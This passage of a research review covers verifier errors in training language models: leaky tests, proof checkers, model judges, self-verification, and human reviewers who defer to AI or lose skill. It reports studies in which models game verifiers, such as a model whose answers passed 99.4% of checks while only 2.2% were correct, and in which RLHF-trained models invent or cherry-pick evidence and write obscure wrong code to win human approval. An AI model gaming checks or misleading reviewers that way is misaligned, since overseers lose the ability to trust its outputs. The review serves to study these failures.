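Unlike with "python", the model did not exploit the gaps, most likely because they had no common trigger. A missing test lets through a particular mistake on a particular task, and learning to make that mistake doesn't help with the next task. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same kinds of wrong output, so training mostly rewarded existing mistakes and did not teach new ones. When a buggy program and a correct one both pass, they get the same score, so the comparison between them doesn't favour the buggy one.

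It is unclear whether the bugs harmed performance on similar new tasks. On new tasks with leaky tests, the first model scored 1.6 points lower after training with the original tests, but a second model scored 1.4 points higher. Larger models, longer programs or longer training might also give a different result.

### What the verdicts cannot reveal

A developer who sees only the verifier's verdicts cannot tell a harmless gap in the verifier from a dangerous one, since the reward rises in both cases. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Two worlds can have the same verifier, with every accepted answer correct in one world and some wrong in the other. Training produces the same answers, verdicts and updates in both, so no analysis of that record alone can tell them apart. A person who knows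 the subject could do so by reading the answers, but would then be acting as a second verifier.

They also derive a condition for accepted errors to make up a growing share of accepted answers. Let s_E, s_C and s_R be the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make accepted errors, correct answers and rejected answers more likely, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share grows when

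(s_E − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + q‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that turn rejected answers into correct ones favour accepted errors even more. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so a problem that has already started tends to get worse.

In their main experiment, a small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the earlier ones. The researchers first taught the model a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures, and then trained it with GRPO. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of them were correct. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates,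 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

Before training, a developer should check the answers that the verifier accepts more strictly and look for what the wrong ones have in common. The risk is greatest if the wrong answers share a feature that the model can easily produce on any question, and answers with that feature are usually wrong. If the errors occur in only a few tasks and have no common feature, fixing the checks for those tasks may be enough.

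These checks must continue during training, because a trigger that is rare in the first answers can appear in nearly all answers a few dozen steps later. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately, at both the start and the end of training. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor substitute for these measurements. In one comparison the review cites, a checker that was far more accurate on such a set improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

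## Proof checkers, model judges and self-verification

A generator can learn to exploit a verifier's systematic errors, so it matters where the verifier's standard comes from. A proof checker applies rules that training cannot change. Another model acting as judge has learned its standard from data and may make some of the same mistakes as the generator. When a model checks its own output, training can change the standard along with the answers.

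### Proof checkers, compilers and tests

A proof checker is a program that confirms, step by step, that a proof written in a formal language follows from its assumptions. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small core program called the kernel does the final check. Unless it has a bug, the kernel rejects every wrong proof, so the false-acceptance rate ψ is zero even if the software that searches for proofs is very unreliable. The true-acceptance rate φ can be well below 1, since the checker rejects a sound argument that skips a step, but the main effect is that the generator needs more attempts.

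Outside controlled experiments, a proof checker is about as close as a verifier gets to an oracle. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery through AI, cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that used Lean to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In theory, an exact check also keeps helping over many rounds of training. Sheen and Zhou extended their analysis of an oracle to repeated training in which the model updates all its parameters. They found that the first model's error shrinks geometrically from round to round if the oracle's tolerance is small compared with the noise in the generator's answers, but can't shrink quickly if the tolerance is loose.

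Suppose a team of AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to more than 10,000 pages, and spelling out every step might expose errors in it.

People could trust the agents' proof without reading it, but they would have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, because the checker cannot verify that these express what mathematicians mean. For example, the classification includes 26 exceptional groups, and a wrong definition of one of them could result in a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. Someone would also have to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, which they could do by having Lean list the assumptions it uses.

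Formal statements are easy to get wrong. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are natural numbers, which cannot be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that looks correct can therefore be trivially true in Lean. If the generator writes the statements as well as the proofs, training rewards it for statements that are easy to prove, whether or not they match the original question.

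Compilers and tests guarantee much less than proof checkers do. A compiler confirms that a program follows the rules of its language, but the program can still compute the wrong thing. A test confirms the output for one input. If the tests for a list-sorting program check only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes all of them. The tests left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to write down.

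Repeating the filter doesn't fix such a gap. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* shows that a model trained only on accepted programs ends up producing programs with the highest possible chance of acceptance. If the empty-list program and a real sorting program both always pass, filtering doesn't favor the real one.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

In maths, the usual filter compares a solution's final answer with the known one. It accepts a solution that claims 9 × 5 = 50 in one step but ends with the correct answer, 45. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) tested a stricter filter that also checks the steps. A program recalculates the arithmetic, looks for quantities that change value without explanation, and rejects impossible results such as a negative number of people.

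The generator was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small language model that scored 80.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, before the experiment. In each of five rounds, it wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 training problems and then trained on the solutions that passed the filter. The table shows its accuracy on the test problems.

| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
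|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 7,473 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Answer matches the most common one | 47,561 | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Answer is correct | 46,836 | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Answer is correct and steps pass | 30,983 | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

Checking the steps removed a third of the solutions with correct answers, but it was the only filter under which accuracy was still rising in round 5. With step checking, the model improved from 45.5% to 51.2% on MATH-500, a harder set of problems that it had not trained on, compared with 46.2% under the answer-only filter.

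The filter allows errors in up to a fifth of the calculations it can read. About a fifth of the solutions contained no calculations it could read, so they passed the arithmetic check automatically. Some of the rejected solutions, which Zhang calls lucky guesses, were probably sound, because the program tracks quantities by simple text matching. The filter still needs the correct answers, and it works only where a program can recalculate the steps, so it could not check an essay.

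### Judges that are other models

When no program can check an output, developers often ask another language model to judge it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often such a judge accepts wrong answers. The judge saw only a maths problem and a proposed solution, not the known answer.

In one experiment, the judge was always OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the size of the generator varied. On GSM8K, the judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a generator with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. The rates for the three largest generators, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to tell apart. A weak model's mistakes are often obvious, while a stronger model's tend to be hidden in a plausible solution. The verifier described in *Checking the Checkers* also caught a smaller share of mistakes as its generator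 improved.

Because of this, the filtered data may improve less than the generator does. If the small generator were wrong on 60% of questions and the large one on 13%, then at these acceptance rates a wrong answer would be accepted on about 7% of all questions with either generator.

A stronger judge catches many more wrong answers. On harder competition problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter generator, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. Both figures are rough because there were only about 78 wrong answers. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Rajput and colleagues count these false rejections as a serious cost, because every rejection in their system sends the question to an expensive model. As a filter for training data, though, GPT-4.1 would have a breakdown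 point of about 0.94, compared with at most 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

Rajput and colleagues then added training in a repeating loop. A small model answers every question, the judge accepts or rejects each answer, and a larger model replaces the rejected ones. The small model then trains on the replacements. In every round, about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong according to the judge's verdicts. The true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%, compared with about 13% when the small model was not trained.

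The small model trained only on the replacements, so learning from falsely accepted answers did not make it worse. The replacements all answered questions it had found hard, in another model's style, and training on them eventually broke its answer format. This happened with replacements from each of three larger models. The 3% estimate comes from a single training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, so another run might not reach 32%. But the gap between estimated and true error is too large to be an accident of one run. It arises because an estimate based on the judge's verdicts leaves out every wrong answer that the judge accepts.

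Even a loop that improved the small model would eventually stall. Suppose the model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and the judge accepts 40% of those answers, or 120. If training on corrections eliminated the other 180 mistakes, the 120 would remain. The judge would then accept every wrong answer the model gave, although the judge hadn't changed.

Rajput and colleagues could test this prediction only in a simulation, where a simple model sorted items into ten classes. The error in the delivered answers started at the 33% that the judge missed, then fell to 25% and stayed there, while the judge estimated it at under 5%. It fell because the model's general improvement also fixed some undetected mistakes. When the model also trained on its accepted answers, as in most self-consuming loops, the error settled at 30%, because the wrong answers that the judge had accepted taught the model to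 repeat its mistakes.

Model judges can also prefer a model's writing for reasons unrelated to quality. Rajput and colleagues cite earlier findings that a judge can favour its own output or text from models in its own family. When choosing between human and generated text, such a judge could throw out some of the best human examples. Rajput and colleagues distinguish this bias from shared mistakes. A judge with no preference for its own style may still accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same error.

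### Filtering by the model's own confidence

A model can also filter its outputs without a judge, by keeping those to which it assigns the highest probability. This failed to find the good answers in the eigenvalue experiment. But Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that filtering by a model's internal confidence scores can prevent collapse, even when all the training data are synthetic. They derive limits on the error under this filtering. Without it, they show, error grows exponentially over the rounds unless training includes enough real data.

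The theorem seems to conflict with the claim by Amin and colleagues that avoiding collapse requires a signal from outside the system that produced the original data, and with the findings of Yi and colleagues, whose verifier works by adding outside information. Much of the conflict disappears if the model that supplies the confidence scores never changes. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026), the method of Fu and colleagues uses the fixed base model to score several candidate answers to each prompt. The base model learned from real data, so it retains information that later models could lose and is in effect an outside verifier for them.

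The Gaussian example shows the limits of this protection. Suppose the true mean is 0, the base model's mean is 0.1, the variance stays at 1, and each round uses 100 values. Without a filter, the mean drifts further and further. If a filter accepts only values within 2 of the base model's mean, the later models' means typically stay within about 0.14 of 0.1. The filter prevents the drift, but it can't move the mean from 0.1 to 0, because the base model contains no information about its own error. Preserving what the base model learned is enough to prevent collapse, but getting closer to the truth requires new information.

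If each new model scores its own outputs, the filter no longer protects against drift, because it is centred on the model's current mean and cuts off both sides equally. It also removes the least typical values each time, which narrows the distribution.

Sumit and colleagues tried a simple version of this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that they trained for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. At the start, they adjusted the model's confidence scores to match its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test. When they kept the more confident half of the answers in each round, the model's average confidence ended up 4.6 percentage points above its accuracy. When they kept a random half, the gap was close to zero. Accuracy was about 56% in both cases, slightly lower than at the start. They ran the confidence filter only once and present the result as a warning.

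They also explain why a model learns nothing, on average, from unfiltered samples of its own output. Training on an answer y moves the model's parameters θ in the direction that makes y more probable, ∇log p(y). If the model draws y from its own distribution p, the average of these moves is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In one run that met the conditions of this argument, with exact sampling and a single pass over each answer, the variety of the model's output stayed level over four rounds. In the standard loop, which passed over each answer twice and left out improbable words, variety (measured as entropy) fell by 60%. Individual samples still cause random drift, but any consistent direction has to come from the filter or from details of the training. With a confidence filter, the direction is towards more confidence.

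### Becoming more confident in the same answers

More confidence can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model's most likely answer is correct on 70% of questions, and it gives that answer with a probability of 60%. On the other 30%, its most likely answer is wrong, and it gives the correct one with a probability of 20%. Sampled answers are then right 48% of the time. If the model learns to always give its most likely answer, it is right 70% of the time. After that it can't improve further, and it no longer gives the occasional correct answer on the other 30% of questions.

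This may explain why the majority filter in Zhang's experiment did nearly as well as the answer key. The most common answer was usually correct, so agreement between samples was a good substitute for checking them. Accuracy peaked in round 3 and then slipped, as it did with the answer key.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Each round in effect raises all the probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. If the power is 2, an answer that starts at 60%, with a single rival at 40%, rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds.

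Under their theorem, the final model will usually give its top answer a probability close to 1. The share of prompts on which it fails shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples per round, and the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. The theorem assumes that the top answer never becomes too improbable and always keeps a clear lead over the runner-up, but it does not require the top answer to be correct. For example, a model whose top answer for the capital of Australia is Sydney would satisfy the theorem by giving Sydney a probability close to 1.

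### Asking a model to check its own work

A developer can also ask the model to examine its own solutions instead of using probabilities. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), a model writes solutions to maths, science and coding questions, filters them by answering prompts about whether they are right, and trains on those that pass. The method uses no outside model or answer key.

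The method relies on checking an answer being easier than finding one, which isn't always true for a language model. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked both abilities during training and found that getting better at a task did not make a model correspondingly better at checking its own answers.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that a model that misses the flaw in its own solution can often find it by comparing that solution with a correct one. They used this to train a verifier. One copy of Qwen3-8B wrote feedback after seeing the correct solution, and another copy learned to write similar feedback without it.

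The verifier was tested on problems that Qwen3-8B had previously solved less than a fifth of the time, and the model could revise each solution up to 20 times in response to feedback. It solved 20.6% of these problems with an untrained copy of itself as verifier and 27.4% with the trained verifier. The untrained verifier's scores rose over the revisions while accuracy stayed flat, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the solutions were improving. The trained verifier needed reference solutions during training but not afterwards.

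### Verifiers that change with the generator

Some models can both produce and interpret images, so a developer can use the same model as generator and verifier. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained such a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to the strength of its own "yes" when it judged whether an image matched the prompt. Three separate models trained to predict human preferences also scored the images, but their scores did not influence the training.

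In one version, the verifier was a frozen copy of the original model. In the other, it shared weights with the generator, so every update to the generator also changed the verifier. Chen and Pan ran each version five times. With the frozen copy, the verifier's scores rose in all five runs, while the panel's scores fell. The table also shows results from two standard tests of whether images match their prompts, along with a score for how well the verifier ranked good images above bad ones in a fixed set, where 0.5 is chance.

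| | Frozen verifier | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval (points) | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| Change on DPG-Bench (points) | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| Ranking ability before training | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ranking ability after training | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Most of the damage occurred even with a frozen verifier, because the generator found images that the verifier scored too highly. These images looked normal and varied, but details no longer matched the prompt. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. When the verifier shared weights with the generator, it also lost some of its ability to tell good images from bad.

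A frozen verifier also goes out of date. As the generator moved away from its starting point, the correlation between the frozen verifier's scores and the panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan tried to fix this by updating the verifier between five rounds of training, using new images that it had labelled itself. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each update and then fell again. The peak was lower each round, from 0.50 in the first to 0.19 in the fifth. The updates could adapt the verifier to the look of the new images, but they also trained it on its own labelling mistakes.

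The panel also consists of models, so the falling correlation doesn't directly measure disagreement with people. But the losses on the two separate tests make it unlikely that the panel was simply wrong.

A control experiment used the model's confidence as the reward, measured by how accurately it could reconstruct an image after adding noise to it. The GenEval score hardly changed, but variety fell much further than with the "yes" reward. Confidence may thus be harder to exploit, as one might hope from the theorem about collapse, while still reducing variety.

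As a remedy, Chen and Pan locked the verifier after a short warm-up and replaced its scores with the panel's on a small share of the images. When the panel scored one image in 16, results on both tests were better than with an outside judge that scored every image.

### Training both roles together

In maths, sharing weights has worked better. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained a single model to solve problems and check solutions at the same time, without an answer key. For each question, they sampled many solutions and measured how many gave the most common answer.

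When most answers agreed, the majority answer became the training label for both roles. When few agreed, the model checked the leading candidates and chose one, or skipped the question if none passed. When agreement was moderate, the method used the majority answer without checking. Li and colleagues chose these rules because checking beat the majority vote by up to about 5 points when agreement was low, but made almost no difference otherwise.

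Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points higher than with training on majority answers alone, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 18.7 points higher. Part of the gain may come from other changes, including a reward for solutions of unusual length, which helps keep the model's methods varied.

The labels probably explain the difference from the image study. Separate attempts at a maths problem rarely arrive at the same wrong number by chance, so strong agreement is decent evidence that an answer is right. The verifier learned mainly from such cases, while the image verifier learned from its own scores on images that the generator had adapted to score well. Agreement is weaker evidence when a model has a consistent misconception, and joint training would then teach the same mistake to both roles.

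An answer key removes that risk. In another experiment, Wu and Raghunathan trained a generator to revise its solutions in response to feedback, with a reward for reaching the known correct answer. When the generator wrote its own feedback, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the specially trained verifier. After 20 revisions the gap was wider, with accuracy at 39.4% using its own feedback and 43.3% using the verifier's. The model could write poor feedback in this setup, but it couldn't earn a reward by approving a wrong answer.

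## Evidence that human reviewers defer to models and lose skill

When no program can check an output and a model judge may share the generator's mistakes, the obvious alternative is human review. People know things the generator doesn't, and updating the generator doesn't change their standards. But a reviewer's verdict adds information only if the reviewer actually judges the output and does it well.

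Human review can fail in several ways that are easy to confuse. A reviewer, even a highly skilled one, may defer to the model by accepting its output without judging it independently. A reviewer may also lose skill, so that even their honest, unaided judgement gets worse. Finally, the model may learn to write wrong answers that look right, which can fool a reviewer who is as skilled and careful as ever. All of these raise the false-acceptance rate.

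Few of the experiments used tasks that produce training data, such as labelling text or rating a model's answers. Most of the evidence on skill comes from hospitals, classrooms and cockpits, and none of those studies trained a model on the results.

### Checking labels that a model has filled in

To save time, developers often have a model label the data first and then pay people to correct the labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored workers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

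Workers caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors where the figure broke the rules about which emissions count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Some of these misses reflect the difficulty of the task more than deference. Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors the same people would have made without them. On one table, only 21% of workers handled the suggested figure correctly. The figure was right, so anyone who trusted the AI would have accepted it, but recognising that it was right took specialised knowledge.

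Two other results do point to deference. Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, though their overall accuracy was no lower because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Some of the workers had taken a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than the sceptics. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI.

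Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference, even though all three suggestions were wrong for half of the workers.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included a comparison group that worked without GPT-4's suggestions. The researchers hired 410 online workers to tag quotes from community conversations with themes from a list. In the main test, five workers read each of 200 quotes about health and vaccination, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, the workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels by majority. Workers who saw GPT-4's labels first chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the interface displayed them.

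The suggestions changed the results. By majority vote, unaided workers found only 4 quotes in which people based their decisions on data, while assisted workers found 19. Assisted workers were no faster, but they felt more confident.

The experiment shows that two common checks on label quality can mislead. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but people who see the same suggestion tend to agree whether or not it is right. Researchers also grade models against human labels, and a model can score higher when it has influenced those labels. GPT-4's average F1 score, which penalises missed and mistaken labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels it had influenced. Themes are a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show how many of the adopted labels were wrong.

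Raters who compare two responses may not notice when their own choice is reversed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online raters to choose the better of two AI responses, as developers do when they collect preference data. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected response as the rater's choice, and the rater had to justify it. Raters missed 91% of these swaps. Some praised details found only in the response they had rejected.

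This failing differs from deference, and an ordinary rating system would have recorded the original choice correctly. Many of the pairs may also have been hard to judge, since the raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Still, the result suggests that a written justification is poor evidence that a rater made a real judgement.

### Deference among experts

Medical studies show that expertise reduces deference but doesn't remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with help from an AI whose suggested rating was deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right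 rating 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. Both gaps include any benefit from the correct suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones.

The same paper cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. Seeing an answer from any source before forming one's own may therefore be enough to cause the problem, even without special trust in machines.

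Experts who commit to an answer first seem to keep it more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). That percentage isn't comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more common, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

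Showing reviewers the AI's reasons may not stop them from deferring to it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of such effects appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. A single figure for human deference would therefore be of little use.

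### Annotators who use models themselves

A worker who pastes the task into a chatbot and submits the reply has deferred to the model completely, and the developer receives model output that looks like human work.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of how many crowd workers use language models. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% relied on them to produce text. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that 34% of participants on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit people for paid studies, admitted to using them for open-ended questions.

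Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers instead of workers, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 respondents who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, who may simply be better at spotting them. Thirty-eight of the 100 had collected such answers to train machine-learning models. (Nine of the survey's 155 respondents also admitted to using AI to fill it in.)

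The 44% figure is the share of researchers who noticed any such answers, so it doesn't show how many answers came from models. The most common clues were a recognisable AI style and suspiciously fast work, though careful prompting can disguise the style. Of the researchers who found such answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them without special treatment.

All of these figures concern written answers. A rater who only clicks on the better of two responses leaves no text to examine, so developers would find it even harder to detect a model's help. The workers in the experiments of Beck, Schroeder and Wu also came from Prolific, so models may have made some of the "human" judgements in those studies.

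### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss is a Polish colonoscopy study that Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced the software. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review, reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these unaided examinations before the introduction and in about 22% after it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that the study involved 19 experienced endoscopists and about 12 weeks of exposure to AI.

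The drop would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.006), but the study was observational. It compared different patients before and after, and had no comparison group of endoscopists who continued to work without AI. Healthier patients or busier doctors in the later period could have produced the same drop as a loss of skill. Twelve weeks is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen and searched less carefully without it. That would be just as bad for patients as lost skill, but easier to reverse.

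A Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a rate that tracks adenoma detection.

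| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the inexperienced group's patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced.

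This study has the stronger design, since the same doctors went through all three phases, but it doesn't rule out skill loss. The experienced group's results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Since the software didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, they may never have relied on it much.

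Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had AI during their first training did better in later independent work than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists.

### Learning with AI, and forgetting without practice

Randomised evidence from education is clearer. Park and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised maths over four 90-minute sessions. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had practised alone. Students who used a second version of the tool, which gave hints but withheld the answers, had no such loss.

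These students were still learning, so the trial shows that people may fail to acquire a skill, not that they may lose one they already have. Failure to acquire the skill may be the more relevant risk for a developer who hires new reviewers and gives them AI help from the first day.

The evidence on programmers is weaker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies of people who supervise AI agents and argues that supervising AI wears down the abilities it requires. It cites findings that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. It also cites findings that some developers feel distant from the code they have to review. These findings describe how developers work and feel, and don't include a test of their unaided skill before and after using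 agents.

Park and colleagues cite work by Casner and Schooler on airline pilots who had long relied on autopilot. In a simulator, 38% failed basic tasks that required keeping track of the flight, although the pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. Reviewing a model's output is more like keeping track of a flight than handling the controls.

Skills also fade when people stop using them altogether. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 189 measurements from 53 studies, which found almost no loss immediately after training but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. After that loss, the average person would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. Cognitive skills that depend on accuracy faded faster than physical skills that depend on speed. A reviewer who approves outputs all day still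 gets some practice, so they should lose less skill than someone who has not practised for a year.

Krakauer built a mathematical model, and Park and colleagues built another, in which people rely on a tool more as their skill falls, and lose skill faster as they rely on it more. In both models, skill can collapse suddenly once the tool is good enough or available enough. In Park and colleagues' model, the tipping point comes when the AI is about 85% as capable as a human expert.

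The data don't yet support such a precise threshold. Park and colleagues calibrated their model by fitting one forgetting rate to one observed decline in each of four fields, including the disputed Polish result. They acknowledge that this leaves no data to test the model. They also fitted it to 15 countries' maths scores, using internet adoption as the measure of reliance on technology, but much else changed in schools over those two decades. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states, one skilled and one dependent, as moderate and indirect.

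### Answers that become more convincing without becoming more correct

A reviewer's error rate can rise even if the reviewer stays the same. Rajput and colleagues found that a model judge has more trouble catching wrong answers from stronger generators, and the same might be true for people. More worryingly, training on human approval may teach a model to win approval without being right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported the first experimental evidence that models can learn to mislead people by accident. They trained two small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. One answered questions about long stories, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human ratings. The other wrote programs and earned a reward for passing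 the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The team then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering to judge the answers about stories, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

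Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. With a reward model built for the task, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. With a general reward model, the acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For wrong programs, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. They also wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests.

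Later work casts doubt on how typical this is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the reward models did not have access to the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could only learn to be more persuasive.

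Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could read the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they gave the newer model the shortened stories, it learned little, but the original problem didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation.

They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that, in general, optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' human evaluations still show that people under time pressure accept many more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue well. But these results are poor evidence that ordinary training produces such a model, because a competent developer would let the reward model see the text that the questions are about.

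### Assistance that makes reviewers better

The experiment closest to a developer's real feedback work comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which paid raters checked whether sentences from Gemini models were accurate. On all 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time.

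The team then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work and measured their accuracy on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were more accurate than unaided raters on sentences the AI had judged correctly (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse on those it had misjudged (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged, because the verdict led them to defer to the AI.

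The best system used the AI's judgments for sentences where it was confident and gave the rest to raters who saw the evidence. With majority voting, it reached 91.3%, so people still improved the results even though the AI was better than they were on average.

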